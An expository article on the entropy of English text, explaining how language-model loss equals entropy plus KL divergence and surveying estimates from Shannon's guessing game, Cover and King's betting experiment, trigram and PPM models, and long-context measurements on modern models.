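# How far language models are from the entropy of text

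## Entropy, loss and the gap between them

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting it to give more probability to the continuations that followed. It predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about four to five characters in English. A model with only this training is called a base model. Chat assistants start as base models and then go through post-training, such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

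Text is partly unpredictable. Almost every writer continues "The capital of France is" the same way, but after "My sister's name is" a predictor can do no better than spread its probability over many names. Even a perfect predictor would therefore have some average error. In information theory, this minimum error is the entropy of the text. A real model's average error, called its loss, equals the entropy plus the gap between the model and a perfect predictor. For real text, researchers can measure only the loss.

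### Surprise, loss and entropy

If a model gives probability q to the token that actually comes next, its surprise at that token is −log q. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprise of one bit, a token with probability 1/8 has three, and a token with probability 1 has zero. Natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is about 1.443 bits. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so the surprise of a passage is the sum of the surprises of its tokens. An efficient code built on the model's probabilities uses about −log₂ q binary digits for a symbol of probability q, which is why *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) calls the quantity code length.

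A model's loss, or cross-entropy, is its average surprise over a body of text, and training reduces it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and expresses it as a number of equally likely options. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 925 stories from Reddit. That is a perplexity of about 13, equivalent to choosing among 13 equally likely tokens at every step.

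Entropy is the same average for a predictor that has the probabilities right. If outcome x occurs with probability p(x), then

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Shannon (1948) showed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that entropy is zero only when the outcome is certain and that, for a fixed number of outcomes, it is greatest when all are equally likely. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Text written with 26 letters and a space has an entropy of at most about 4.75 bits per symbol.

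### Loss is entropy plus divergence

Let p stand for the true probabilities and q for the model's. Outcomes arrive at the rates p, while the model pays −log q for each, so its loss is

L = −Σ p(x) log q(x).

Adding and subtracting log p(x) inside the sum splits it in two:

L = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is never negative, because ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z. Setting z = q/p gives Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0, where the left-hand side is the negative of the KL divergence. The divergence is zero only when q and p are identical.

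In text, the probabilities depend on what came before, so both terms become averages over contexts. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) write the loss of a language model in this form in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. The first term is the entropy floor, which does not depend on the model, and the second is the model's excess loss. An ideal predictor gives every continuation its true probability and has zero excess loss, so its loss equals the floor.

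If a model gives a fair coin a 75% chance of heads and a 25% chance of tails, its loss is −log₂ 0.75 = 0.415 bits on heads and −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits on tails. Each comes up half the time, so the average loss is (0.415 + 2)/2 = 1.2075 bits. The coin's entropy is 1 bit, so the loss exceeds the entropy by 0.2075 bits. The formula for the divergence gives the same figure: ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) = −0.2925 + 0.5 = 0.2075.

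The loss of 1.2075 bits alone does not determine how much of it is entropy and how much is excess. A source with three unequal outcomes can have an entropy of exactly 1.2075 bits, and an ideal predictor of that source would have the same loss with no excess.

The model's own stated uncertainty does not settle the matter either. The 75/25 forecast has an entropy of 0.811 bits, which is below the true entropy of the coin. Calibration is not enough to fix this. A model is calibrated if, across all the occasions on which it makes a given forecast, the outcomes occur at the forecast rates. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that such a model's average entropy equals its loss, but they also point out that a predictor that ignores the context and always reports the overall frequency of each token is perfectly calibrated, even though it predicts very poorly. Scheibner and colleagues compared average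 entropy and loss in four models and found that they agreed closely at long contexts in three of them. They note that this would happen if the models were close to the true distribution, but that it could also happen for other reasons.

### Why more context cannot raise the entropy

The conditional entropy Hₙ is the entropy of the next symbol given the n symbols before it, averaged over all the contexts that occur. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) calculates the first few values from published tables of letter frequencies. If all 26 letters were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.70 bits per letter. It falls to 4.14 bits with the actual letter frequencies (H₀), 3.56 given one preceding letter (H₁), and about 3.3 given two (H₂).

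The sequence can never rise, because an ideal predictor that sees n + 1 earlier symbols can ignore the most distant one and do as well as an ideal predictor that sees n. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* contains the general result that knowing one thing never increases the average uncertainty about another, and leaves it unchanged only if the two are independent. This is true only on average, and a particular extra paragraph may well make the next word harder to guess, for instance by introducing a second suspect into a detective story.

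Hₙ never rises as n grows and cannot go below zero, so it must approach a limit, which is the entropy rate. If earlier text had no influence beyond some distance, Hₙ would reach the entropy rate at that distance and stop falling. This argument doesn't establish how fast Hₙ approaches its limit or whether the limit is above zero, and neither question is settled for natural language.

All this assumes a source whose statistics are the same at every position. Shannon also assumed that averages along one very long text match averages over all the texts the source could produce. Real writing can only approximate these assumptions, though the approximation may be tolerable. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, measured loss against context length a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through long books and scientific documents,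 and the curves were nearly the same.

The entropy rate can also be used to estimate the number of plausible long passages. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* shows that, at a rate of H bits per symbol, one can for most purposes treat long passages of N symbols as though only 2^(HN) of them existed, all equally likely. Shannon later used people's guesses to estimate that the rate for English is on the order of one bit per letter. One bit per letter gives about 10³⁰ plausible passages of a hundred letters, out of the roughly 10¹⁴³ strings of that length that the 27-symbol alphabet allows.

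### Why a measured loss bounds the entropy only from above

Since the KL divergence is never negative, the loss of any predictor is at least Hₙ for the context it had, and Hₙ is at least the entropy rate. The lowest loss any predictor has achieved on a source of text is therefore an upper bound on the entropy rate of that source, apart from sampling error.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues apply the cap to web text from August 2026. Among the models they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had the lowest loss, 0.3337 nats per byte, so they rule out any higher value for the entropy. Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, scored 0.3952 on nearly the same text, so its loss must exceed the entropy by at least about 0.06. The identity allows the DeepSeek model's excess to be anything from zero to the full 0.3337. Ranking models is easy because the entropy cancels when one model's loss is subtracted from another's, but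 without knowing the entropy it is hard to measure how far any model is from it.

The bound holds only for text that is new to the model. A model that has memorized a passage can predict it almost perfectly, so its loss there may be far below the entropy of the source. This is a practical concern for models trained on much of the public internet. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues chose recent pages to reduce the overlap, but conceded that recent pages can quote old ones. Scheibner and colleagues included dated BBC news articles in their test material for the same reason.

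Measuring the entropy of text directly would require the true probability of every continuation after every context, and the only direct way to estimate those probabilities is by counting. Counting works only for very short contexts. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an alphabet of about 45 symbols already allows some four million contexts of four characters, and its estimates go no further than six. With long contexts, counting also underestimates the entropy. A given passage of a hundred words will usually occur only once in any collection, so a raw count would give its one recorded continuation a probability of one, and the estimated entropy would be zero. A bigger collection helps very little, because the number of possible passages grows exponentially with their length.

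Researchers therefore use substitutes for the true distribution, each with its own assumption. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated excess loss at individual points in a text by measuring the divergence of smaller models from a stronger one. This gives the distance to the stronger model but misses any errors they share. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), a theoretical study of how predictability depends on context, uses the measured loss of language models as a proxy for the conditional entropy. That is safe for its purpose if the excess is small or about the same at every context length, but neither condition can be checked from the loss alone. A third approach is to fit a curve to the losses of many models and read off the constant at which it levels out, which may or may not equal the entropy of the text.

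### What a floor is relative to

"The entropy of text" is shorthand. A floor belongs to a particular source of text, a particular amount of context and a particular unit.

The source is the imagined process that produced the collection, and Lufkin and colleagues stress that their measures describe such a process and not any single document. Different sources can have quite different entropy floors, so a loss measured on one collection can't be used to estimate the floor of another. Scheibner and colleagues found clearly higher losses on poetry than on web pages or Wikipedia, though they could not tell how much of this was due to the poems and how much to the models' training data. Losses can differ even between two samples of web text. In tests by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 0.430 nats per byte on pages from 2019 and 0.366 on pages from August 2026.

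Context length matters because Hₙ falls as n grows. A model limited to one sentence of context might have a loss close to the minimum possible with that much context but still well above the entropy rate.

The effect of the unit is easiest to see in Shannon's tables, which he computed both with and without the space as a 27th letter. Given the two previous symbols, he calculated 3.3 bits per letter without the space and 3.1 bits per symbol with it. Over longer stretches, the space carries almost no information because the surrounding letters nearly always show where a word ends. Including it spreads the same information over 5.5 symbols per word instead of 4.5, which multiplies the figure per symbol by 0.818 without making the English any more predictable.

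### Converting between units

Papers report losses in nats per token, bits per character and bits per byte. Conversion is possible because the total surprise of a passage does not depend on how one cuts it up. The probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its bytes, each given the ones before, and *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) derives from this that the loss per byte is the loss per token times the ratio of tokens to bytes. More generally, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, point out, any reversible way of dividing text into tokens preserves its total entropy. With the change from nats to bits, the formula is

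bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (nats per token) ÷ 0.693,

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. For bits per character, count characters in place of bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, so the two figures nearly agree for English. They diverge for a language such as Chinese, where most characters take three.

Here is the loss that Zhong and colleagues measured on Reddit stories, converted at an assumed four characters per token:

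| Unit | Value |
|---|---|
| Nats per token | 2.56 |
| Bits per token | 3.69 |
| Bits per character | 0.92 |
| Perplexity per token | 12.9 |
| Perplexity per character | 1.9 |

The weak point of this conversion is the assumed number of characters per token. Across the nine collections and four models that Scheibner and colleagues examined, the average ranged from 3.59 (a poetry collection) to 4.79 (web text). At those ratios, the same 2.56 nats per token would be 1.03 or 0.77 bits per character. Lufkin and colleagues found a wider range among single documents, from about 2.4 to 5.5 bytes per token. A sound conversion uses a ratio measured on the same text and with the same tokenizer as the loss. For the same reason, per-token perplexities are not comparable between models that divide text differently.

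## Estimates from people guessing and betting on letters

Anyone who reads English fluently can predict much of it, though nobody could write down the probabilities. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon used this ability to estimate the entropy over contexts far too long to study by counting letter sequences. He asked a person to guess a text letter by letter and calculated bounds on the entropy from the number of guesses. In 1978 Cover and King had people bet on the letters instead. Writers often quote the best-known results, which lie between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, as the entropy of English, but these results also depend on how well the people predicted.

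### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon used an alphabet of 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. In a first trial, a person guessed each symbol of an unfamiliar passage once and then learned the right answer. The person got 89 of 129 symbols right, and most of the errors were at the beginnings of words and syllables. For his estimates, Shannon had the person keep guessing until they were right, and recorded how many guesses each symbol took. In one passage of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times and the second 8 times, and only 8 symbols took more than five guesses.

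For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 random 15-letter samples from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. Guessing each sample letter by letter, starting with the first, gave 100 results for each context length from 0 to 14 letters. A separate test supplied 100 letters of context. *Entropy of English text* (Moradi, Grzymala-Busse and Roberts, 1998) identifies the subject as Shannon's wife. The subject could consult a dictionary and tables of letter and word frequencies. For contexts of no letters and one letter, Shannon calculated the best possible guesses from the tables.

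Let qᵢ be the share of letters found on guess i. Shannon proved that, for an ideal guesser,

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ Hₙ ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

With 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the bounds came to 0.6 and 1.3 bits. Some of his other results, in bits per character, were:

| Letters known | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.42 |
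| 5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

For an ideal guesser, neither bound can rise as the context grows, so the jump between five and six known letters is mostly sampling error. This error remained even after Shannon averaged the smallest counts together.

### Why the bounds hold

Shannon explained the upper bound by imagining an identical twin of the subject, who would make exactly the same guesses. The twin could recover the text from the list of guess numbers alone. If the number is 4, the letter is the twin's fourth guess. Once the earlier text is known, the guess number and the letter determine each other, so both have the same conditional entropy, Hₙ. The formula −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ is the entropy of the guess numbers when the earlier text is ignored. Ignoring information cannot lower the average uncertainty, so the formula gives at least Hₙ. A poor guesser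 also produces a valid upper bound, but a looser one.

The lower bound does require an ideal guesser, who always names the most probable remaining letter. In a given context, let p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on be the probabilities of the letters in the order they are guessed. Shannon split this distribution into flat layers. The layer that covers the first i letters gives each of them a probability of pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁, so its total weight is i(pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁). The i letters are equally likely within the layer, so its entropy is log₂ i. Knowing which layer a letter came from can only reduce the average uncertainty about the letter, so the entropy in this context is at least the weighted average over the layers, Σ i(pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁) log₂ i. Averaging over all contexts turns each pᵢ into qᵢ and gives the bound. If the guesser gets the order wrong, some of the differences pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁ are negative and the proof fails.

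If an ideal guesser finds 80% of letters on the first guess, 10% on the second and 10% on the third, the upper bound is 0.8 × 0.322 + 2 × 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.92 bits. Only the i = 3 term of the lower bound is above zero, so the lower bound is 3 × 0.1 × 1.585 = 0.48 bits.

Two texts with different entropies can both lead an ideal guesser to get 80% of letters on the first guess, 10% on the second and 10% on the third. In one text, every letter has three possibilities with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the entropy is 0.92 bits per letter. In the other, 70% of the letters are certain and the remaining 30% are equally likely to be any of three letters. The first guess is still right 80% of the time (the 70% plus a third of the 30%), but the entropy is only 0.3 × 1.585 = 0.48 bits per letter. In English, too, some letters are much easier to predict than others. *The predictability of letters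 in written english* (Schürmann and Grassberger, 2007) puts the entropy of a word's first letter at roughly four times that of a letter deep inside it. The upper bound calculated from guess counts would therefore be too high even with ideal guessing.

### Betting instead of guessing

The order of a person's guesses shows which letter they think is most likely, but not how much more likely they think it is than the others. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) draws a similar distinction between predicting a response and estimating a distribution. Someone who wants to call a biased coin correctly as often as possible should always name the more likely side, whether its probability is 55% or 95%.

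Cover and King's method, described in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978), makes the subject reveal the probabilities. Before each letter, the subject divides all their capital among the 27 symbols. The stake on the correct symbol pays 27 for 1, and the subject loses the rest. If b(x) is the share of capital on the symbol x that appears, the bet multiplies the capital by 27b(x). Starting from a capital of 1, the subject has after n symbols

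Sₙ = 27ⁿ × b(x₁) × b(x₂) × … × b(xₙ).

Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives

(1/n) log₂ Sₙ = log₂ 27 + (1/n) Σ log₂ b(xₖ).

The last term is the subject's average surprise with a minus sign in front. Rearranging gives the estimate in the form that Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, a set of lecture slides, uses:

estimate = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ.

This estimate is the subject's loss, so on average it exceeds the entropy unless the stakes match the true probabilities. Betting in proportion to those probabilities also makes the capital grow fastest in the long run. A subject who always spreads the capital evenly never gains or loses, so the estimate is log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. A subject with a loss of 1.3 bits multiplies the capital by about 11 with each letter, which would turn one dollar into about 10⁷⁸ dollars over 75 letters.

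Betting removes the ambiguity in the guess counts. In the text with 70% certain letters and 30% three-way ties, an ideal gambler bets all the capital when the next letter is certain and a third of it on each of the three candidates when they are tied. The resulting estimate is 0.48 bits, which is the true entropy. The upper bound from guessing was 0.92 bits.

In the main experiment, twelve students and professors at Stanford bet on 75 characters of *Jefferson the Virginian*. They could read the book up to that point and spent an average of five hours each. Their individual estimates ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019, *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*). In a second experiment, two people bet on 220 characters of a popular psychology book. Their estimates were 1.26 and 1.30 bits.

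Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, report a combined figure of 1.25 bits for the twelve subjects, from a weighted average of their betting schemes. Averaging the subjects' final capital instead gives 1.34 bits, the figure in Tune's slides. The best gambler dominates that average because capital grows exponentially. Even if the other eleven had finished with nothing, the average would give 1.29 + (log₂ 12)/75 = 1.34 bits.

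Betting has its own weakness. Mahoney points out in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* that people tend to give unlikely events too much probability, which raises the estimate. For example, if one letter has a probability of 97.4% and each of the other 26 symbols has 0.1%, the entropy is 0.30 bits. A cautious gambler who stakes 74% on the favorite and 1% on each alternative has a loss of 0.60 bits, twice the entropy. The same person would do as well as an ideal guesser in Shannon's game, which is insensitive to this kind of error because the favorite still comes first.

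Betting is also slow and tiring. Ren and colleagues tried to run the betting experiment online, but went back to having subjects guess because most gave up before finishing.

### More people and other books

Shannon based his estimate at each context length on only 100 letters. To test how much this matters, Ren and colleagues collected 172,954 letter predictions from 683 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The text was 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest upper bound they measured directly was 1.41 bits, at the seventieth letter. Since the entropy rate is a limit, they also fitted a curve to the bounds and extended it to unlimited context.

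They then repeated the calculation on random subsets of the data. With 100 guessing sessions, the middle 90% of the estimates ran from 1.12 to 1.47 bits, with a mean of 1.34. With 1,000 sessions, the range narrowed to 1.38 to 1.44 and the mean rose to 1.41. Small samples tend to miss rare, difficult letters, so they give estimates that are too low. Shannon's 1.3 could therefore be lower than what his own method would give with more data.

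Ren and colleagues' final estimate, 1.22 bits, uses only the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per letter. They argue that inattentive subjects should not count because entropy concerns the best possible prediction. But selecting sessions by score also favors easy sentences, lucky guesses, and people who searched for the sentences online, which the researchers could not prevent. The 1.41 bits from all the sessions seems a safer estimate, though searching could have lowered it too.

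Earlier experiments disagreed about whether people benefit from long contexts. Burton and Licklider (1955) used ten novels, with a different person guessing letters in each, and found little improvement beyond 32 letters. Moradi and colleagues found similar results using 100 passages of 64 letters from each of two books, a novel and a textbook on signal processing. The upper bound for the novel leveled off at about 2.05 bits in their accepted draft, though Ren and colleagues quote the result as 1.6. In the much larger online experiment, the share of correct first guesses kept rising, to nearly 80% at 100 letters, which supports Shannon. The smaller studies may have had too few observations to detect a slow improvement.

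Moradi and colleagues also had eight people guess the 32nd letter of 100 passages from each of four books. The signal-processing textbook had the lowest upper bound for seven of the eight, with values ranging from 1.62 to 2.28 bits across readers. A government aviation handbook reached 3.0 bits for one reader, but it was the hardest book for only four of the eight. The textbook result is surprising because Shannon had remarked that newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry generally led to somewhat poorer scores than ordinary literary English. Differences between readers were about as large as differences between books, so it is difficult to rank the books by entropy from these data.

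Each language needs its own experiments. Levitin and Reingold (1994) developed an improved prediction method and applied it to printed Hebrew, but their result is not an estimate for English. Ren and colleagues consider the guessing game practically impossible for Chinese or Japanese, where finding the right character could take thousands of guesses.

### Narrowing the range between the bounds

Shannon's bounds are more than a factor of two apart. Mahoney tried to find where the entropy probably lies between them by having a computer program play the game. The program used the previous five characters to assign a probability to each possible next character, so he could calculate its loss exactly. He then ranked the characters by probability, counted the position of the correct one as the number of guesses, and computed Shannon's two bounds from those counts.

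On the first 10,000 characters of Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, the bounds were 2.01 and 3.13 bits and the program's loss was 3.03, about 91% of the way from the lower bound to the upper bound. On the whole novel, which gave the program more text to learn from, the bounds were 1.42 and 2.45 bits and the loss was 2.06, 63% of the way up. More context had a similar effect. On *Alice in Wonderland*, the loss was 86% of the way up with one letter of context and 66% with five. Mahoney suggests that a better predictor separates easy letters from hard ones more sharply, which moves its loss away from the upper bound.

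Shannon's tables provide a check at one letter of context, where he could calculate the entropy directly as 3.32 bits. His bounds from the guessing experiment were 2.50 and 3.42 bits, so the true value was 89% of the way from the lower bound to the upper, close to Mahoney's 86%.

Mahoney assumed that for natural language the value would lie less than 60% of the way from the lower bound to the upper bound. Applied to Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits, this gives at most about 1.0 bits. Mahoney also smoothed Shannon's raw counts differently, which moved the bounds to 0.68 and 1.43 bits and the result to about 1.1. He extrapolated the 60% from a program that did not model words or grammar, and he had no direct evidence for it in people. He had also located the program's loss between the bounds, not the entropy of the novels, so by analogy his 1.1 bits estimates the loss a person would have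 if they could turn their expectations into accurate bets.

### Human performance and the entropy of English

Cover and King's results show that a person's excess loss can be large. All twelve subjects bet on the same 75 characters, so the whole spread from 1.29 to 1.90 bits came from differences between the subjects. A guessing score further overstates the entropy because it ignores how the difficulty varies from letter to letter.

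A subject's errors can make the lower bound false, whereas they can only loosen the upper bound. Suppose a text is completely predictable, so its entropy is zero, but the subject loses concentration on one letter in five and needs a second guess, giving q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.2. The upper-bound formula gives 0.72 bits, which is still a valid upper bound. The lower-bound formula gives 2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.40 bits, which is higher than the true entropy. Teahan and Cleary report that Cover and King considered Shannon's lower bound of limited meaning for this kind of reason, calling it a "lower bound to an upper bound".

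Shannon knew that his proof covered only ideal prediction, but he argued that the lower bound is well below the entropy whenever the possible letters are not equally likely. By his rough calculations, this gap more than made up for human mistakes. In support, Moradi and colleagues cite a 1971 analysis by Maixner, which found that the bound would fail only for an exceptionally poor guesser and a quite unusual type of language. The bound plausibly holds for an attentive reader of ordinary prose, but as Debowski (2018) notes, the method requires near-optimal guesses, and the guess counts alone can't establish how close to optimal they were. Shannon's 0.6 bits is a reasonable estimate of a lower bound, but he did not prove that the entropy is at least that high.

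Human performance is the right thing to measure for some purposes, such as Mahoney's. He wanted a benchmark for artificial intelligence, and argued that predicting text as well as a person would amount to solving AI. A program that reaches 1.3 bits per character on Shannon's text has matched a good human guesser by that standard. It could still be far above the entropy of the text, because nobody knows how far above it the human was. Later experiments that compare people with language models at predicting whole tokens also don't show how far either is from the entropy.

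Even with ideal guessing, 0.6 bits would be a lower bound only on the entropy given 100 letters of context, and the entropy rate could be lower. If readers stop improving after 32 letters, or after 100, the reason may be their limited memory or patience, and more context might still make the text more predictable. Shannon thought his figures were levelling off at around 100 letters, but Scheibner and colleagues note that Hilberg later read the same data as a decline that might continue toward zero.

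## Upper bounds from computer models, and how they fall with longer context

A computer model can process millions of characters, so it avoids the small samples and tired subjects of the experiments with people. Since a model's average loss on unseen text cannot be below the entropy, researchers have lowered the upper bound with better models since the early 1990s. Recent models can also use thousands of characters of context, which gives new evidence on whether the entropy rate of English is above zero.

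### The trigram model of 1992

*An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) sets out the procedure. A researcher builds a model that gives a probability to every string of characters, takes a long sample of text not used to build it, and divides the sample's total surprise by its number of characters. If long texts from the source are representative of the source as a whole, the result approaches the model's loss as the sample grows. Compression programs provide upper bounds in the same way. Arithmetic coding can use any such model to compress a text into a file less than two bits longer than the text's total surprise.

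The IBM team's own model was a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The team counted word sequences in 583 million words of news, office correspondence, court depositions, encyclopedias and other writing. Many three-word sequences never occur even in that much text, so the model blends the trigram frequencies with those of word pairs and single words. Smaller models handle unknown words, capital letters and spacing.

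The test text was the Brown Corpus (named after the university), about a million words from 500 documents first published in 1961. The loss was 1.75 bits per character, with an alphabet of 95 printable characters. Choosing the words accounted for 1.61 bits, and spelling, capitals and spacing for the other 0.14. The standard Unix compression program of the time needed 4.43 bits per character. Brown and colleagues called the trigram idea linguistically "almost moronic", since it ignores meaning and everything more than two words back. They expected better models to lower the loss.

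### Why bounds on different texts cannot be ranked

Four years later, Teahan and Cleary reached 1.46 bits per character using prediction by partial matching (PPM), which models characters rather than words. PPM counts the characters that have followed each recent string of up to five characters and blends the counts for strings of different lengths. They tested it on the last chapter of *Jefferson the Virginian*, the book Shannon had used, with its text reduced to 27 symbols.

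Most of the gain came from training the program on other text first. Without this training, it needed 2.40 bits per character for the chapter. After training on the rest of the book and the five later volumes of the same biography, it needed 1.60. Replacing common letter pairs such as "th" with single symbols reduced this to 1.49. Adding Jefferson's own writings to the training text reduced it further to 1.46, while adding the Brown Corpus instead gave 1.48. The 1.46 figure is a valid upper bound, but it applies to the entropy of this chapter for a reader who already knows the author's other volumes.

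The drop from 1.75 to 1.46 is therefore not a measure of progress, because the texts, the alphabets and the amounts of related training text all differ. The text alone can matter a great deal. Teahan and Cleary ran the same program, with no earlier reading, on four collections in the 27-symbol alphabet:

| Collection | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| King James Bible | 1.57 |
| *Jefferson and His Time* (six volumes) | 1.62 |
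| Jane Austen's novels | 1.66 |
| Brown Corpus | 1.94 |

These figures span 0.36 bits, more than the 0.29 bits between the two bounds. The Brown Corpus changes author and subject about every 2,000 words, so a program that learns from earlier text has less relevant material to use.

A fair comparison needs the same text and the same alphabet. On the 75 characters that Cover and King's subjects had bet on, the PPM program's loss was 1.73 bits, within the subjects' range of 1.29 to 1.90. Teahan and Cleary doubted that purely character-based models could improve dramatically. In tests by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has since reached 0.3337 nats (about 0.48 bits) per byte. Those tests used web pages, which are a different kind of text.

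### Test text in the training data

A bound is falsely low if the model was built with information from the test text. Brown and colleagues describe the extreme case, a model that gives the test sample a probability of one and so has zero loss. They warn that even allowing only the characters that occur in the test sample, or taking the vocabulary from it, would have lowered their figure and made it invalid as a bound. Their vocabulary came from dictionaries, lists of names and similar sources. It lacked "Khrushchev", which occurs 68 times in the Brown Corpus, so the model treated the name as a random string, at about 6.6 bits per letter.

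Good performance on new text does not rule out memorization. Badger and Neligeorge (2025) argue in *Know Your Limits* that a model must get worse at predicting new text if training pushes its loss on the training data below that data's entropy. But their proof relies on an inequality that holds for a model fixed in advance, and a trained model depends on its training data.

Even when memorization makes a model worse at predicting new text, the effect can be tiny. Suppose a model puts half its probability on exact copies of its million training documents, spread evenly, and the other half on ideal prediction. It would need at most one bit more than an ideal predictor to encode a whole new document, and at most about 21 bits to encode a training document of any length. The model would be almost ideal on new text, but its loss on training text would be useless as a bound on entropy.

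### Contexts of ten thousand characters

The trigram model used two words of context and the PPM program about five characters. Scheibner and colleagues measured how the loss changes as the context grows to about 10,000 characters. They used three models released by large developers (OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B) and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained on at most a hundredth as much data. Their nine text collections included English Wikipedia, BBC news, stories with summaries and analyses, poetry, and C4, a filtered collection of more than 365 million web documents. For the main C4 curve, they averaged over 30,000 strings of 4,096 tokens and left out shorter documents, so every context length drew on the same strings.

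With 100 characters of context, the losses on C4 lie within Shannon's bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. They keep falling slowly as the context grows, with no sign of a plateau at 10,000 characters. All four models differ noticeably below 100 characters, but three of them have almost identical losses beyond 1,000. The researchers' own model has a somewhat higher loss that falls more slowly, but its curve has the same general shape.

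The loss on Wikipedia also keeps falling, but more slowly than on C4. On a large collection of poetry from Project Gutenberg, it seems to plateau. The poetry strings were only half as long, about 8,000 characters, and each may contain several short poems. One poem may not help much in predicting the next, so the plateau doesn't necessarily mean that context stops mattering within a long poem.

As the context grows, the model becomes almost certain of an increasing share of tokens. Scheibner and colleagues call this "emergent certainty", and it accounts for roughly half the decline in the model's average uncertainty. The other half comes from the remaining tokens, which gradually become somewhat easier to predict. The researchers saw no similar buildup of near-certain tokens at short contexts, though one might have expected the rules of spelling and grammar to produce it.

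Scheibner and colleagues take the falling loss as evidence of direct dependencies across nearly 10,000 characters. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because a model's excess loss can also shrink with context. For example, a model trained on all kinds of writing and tested only on recipes will at first give some probability to continuations that no recipe would contain, and stop once the earlier text has made the genre clear. Its loss would fall even if a predictor given the genre in advance gained nothing from the extra context. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that the test collections differed from the models' training data, so the losses cannot be expected to converge to the entropy of the training distribution.

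Memorization could have a similar effect, since a model may need some context before it can recognize a page and continue it from memory. C4 is an old and widely used collection, and Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model on a filtered subset of it. Memorization is less of a concern with the dated BBC articles. The researchers report a consistent trend of continuing decline across their collections, so memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

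They also made a measurement that needs no language model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance and calculated the mutual information, which is how much knowing one character reduces the uncertainty about the other. On C4 it drops steeply over the first five to ten characters and then declines very slowly, roughly as the distance to the power −0.12, so a tenfold increase in distance lowers it by only about a quarter. Wikipedia has less mutual information at long distances, and it falls more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters. Characters thousands of positions apart are therefore related, but this doesn't show that the distant text contains anything useful that the text in between does not.

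The true entropy might also fall faster than the measured loss as context grows. When Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model, its loss at short contexts soon settled, while its loss at long contexts kept falling slowly. Models may therefore have more left to learn about long contexts, which would make the loss a looser upper bound there.

One explanation for the slow decline is that a document has some hidden property, such as its subject or style, which becomes clearer as one reads. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* develops a version of this idea in which documents differ in their underlying grammar. Scheibner and colleagues point out that such a model must still explain why some collections show no plateau. The uncertainty left once the hidden property is known would have to be less than half a bit per character.

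### Hilberg's conjecture and the limit of the entropy

Wolfgang Hilberg, a German engineer, published an alternative reading of Shannon's data in 1990. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011), he redrew Shannon's graph with logarithmic scales on both axes and saw that about a dozen points lay roughly on a straight line. He conjectured that the total entropy of a passage grows as the square root of its length, so a passage four times as long would contain only twice as much information.

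Later researchers generalized the conjecture. In the modern form, the total entropy of n symbols is approximately

hn + An^(1−γ),

where h is the entropy rate, A is a constant and γ is between 0 and 1. The entropy of the next symbol is the rate at which this total grows, so

Hₙ ≈ h + A(1−γ)n^(−γ).

Hilberg's original proposal has h = 0 and γ = 1/2. The general form, often called Hilberg's law, also allows h to be positive, in which case Hₙ falls toward h by the same kind of power law. If the entropy rate were zero, every page of a real text would still contain new information, but the amount per page would keep shrinking as the text went on.

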